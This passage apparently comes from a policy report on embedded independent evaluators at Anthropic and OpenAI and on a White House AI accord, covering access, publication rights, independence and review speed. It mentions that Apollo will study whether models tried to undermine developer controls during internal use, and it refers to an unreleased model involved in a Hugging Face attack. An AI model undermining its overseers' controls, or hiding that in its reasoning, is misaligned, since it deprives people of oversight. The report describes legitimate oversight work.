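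In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

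Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. This is a stronger position than METR had in its earlier study of the pace of Anthropic's research. In that study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, though METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on what was missing.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR was able to read the private version of the August risk report and say publicly that the published version understated the acceleration. A regulator who received only a summary could not have compared the two versions.

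METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture, whose independence is more doubtful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may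 technically meet the requirement, but it still has a reason to avoid upsetting a business partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. METR takes no payment, though it accepts free use of the labs' models.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. If METR finds a model unsafe for internal use, it can tell Anthropic and the public, but it can't stop Anthropic's staff from using the model.

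### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, after signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four will work there only briefly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

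Apollo's work is the most relevant to internal use. It will examine whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls while OpenAI's staff were using them, and whether signs of this would be visible in the models' reasoning. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

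Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

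Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and the work is valuable, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

Having to inform OpenAI is likely to discourage people who are already nervous. In October, the company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid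 to speak, and if that is true, evaluators would lose a great deal. California's anonymous reporting channel operates inside the company, so it doesn't help an employee who wants to talk to Apollo.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to monitor models during training and deployment, have an internal team confirm that the controls work, and bring in an outside auditor. The accord also provides for oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Monitoring during training matters because controls that covered only released models would have missed the unreleased one that took part in the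 Hugging Face attack.

The accord had no detailed timetable until the companies met officials on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each board "will aim to" meet by that January date to review compliance. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had already admitted or signed up outside evaluators, and OpenAI presented its pilot as support for its commitments under the accord. A company that misses a deadline can expect bad publicity but no penalty under the accord itself.

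### Cost, secrecy and speed

Outside review needs skilled people, and most of them already work for a lab. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators have no obvious business model. But the cost is small for the labs. If each of METR's six evaluators cost $1 million a year, the total would be about 0.03 percent of what Anthropic was spending on computing in early 2026. The more serious complaint is that six people are too few. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the number of evaluators should grow as the models become more capable.

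Secrecy is a stronger objection, and it was Anthropic's reason for removing METR's evidence. But the fear of helping competitors doesn't justify keeping information from regulators. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. AI regulators would need secure facilities and technical staff before labs could safely give them comparable information.

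Labs may also object that review would slow their research. Assessing every snapshot and new tool would be unworkable, and Kwon and Casper accept that overly broad rules could discourage useful experiments. Reviewing each substantially more capable model would interrupt research much less. Anthropic's first check on Mythos Preview delayed its agentic use by one day.

More often, the review is too slow. METR spent about eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic's research, almost twice as long as Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before it was announced. METR's 5 November review of the August risk report assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. Evaluators who already work inside a lab should be faster, since they don't have to negotiate access for each new model. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if it doesn't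 have much influence on the lab's decisions.
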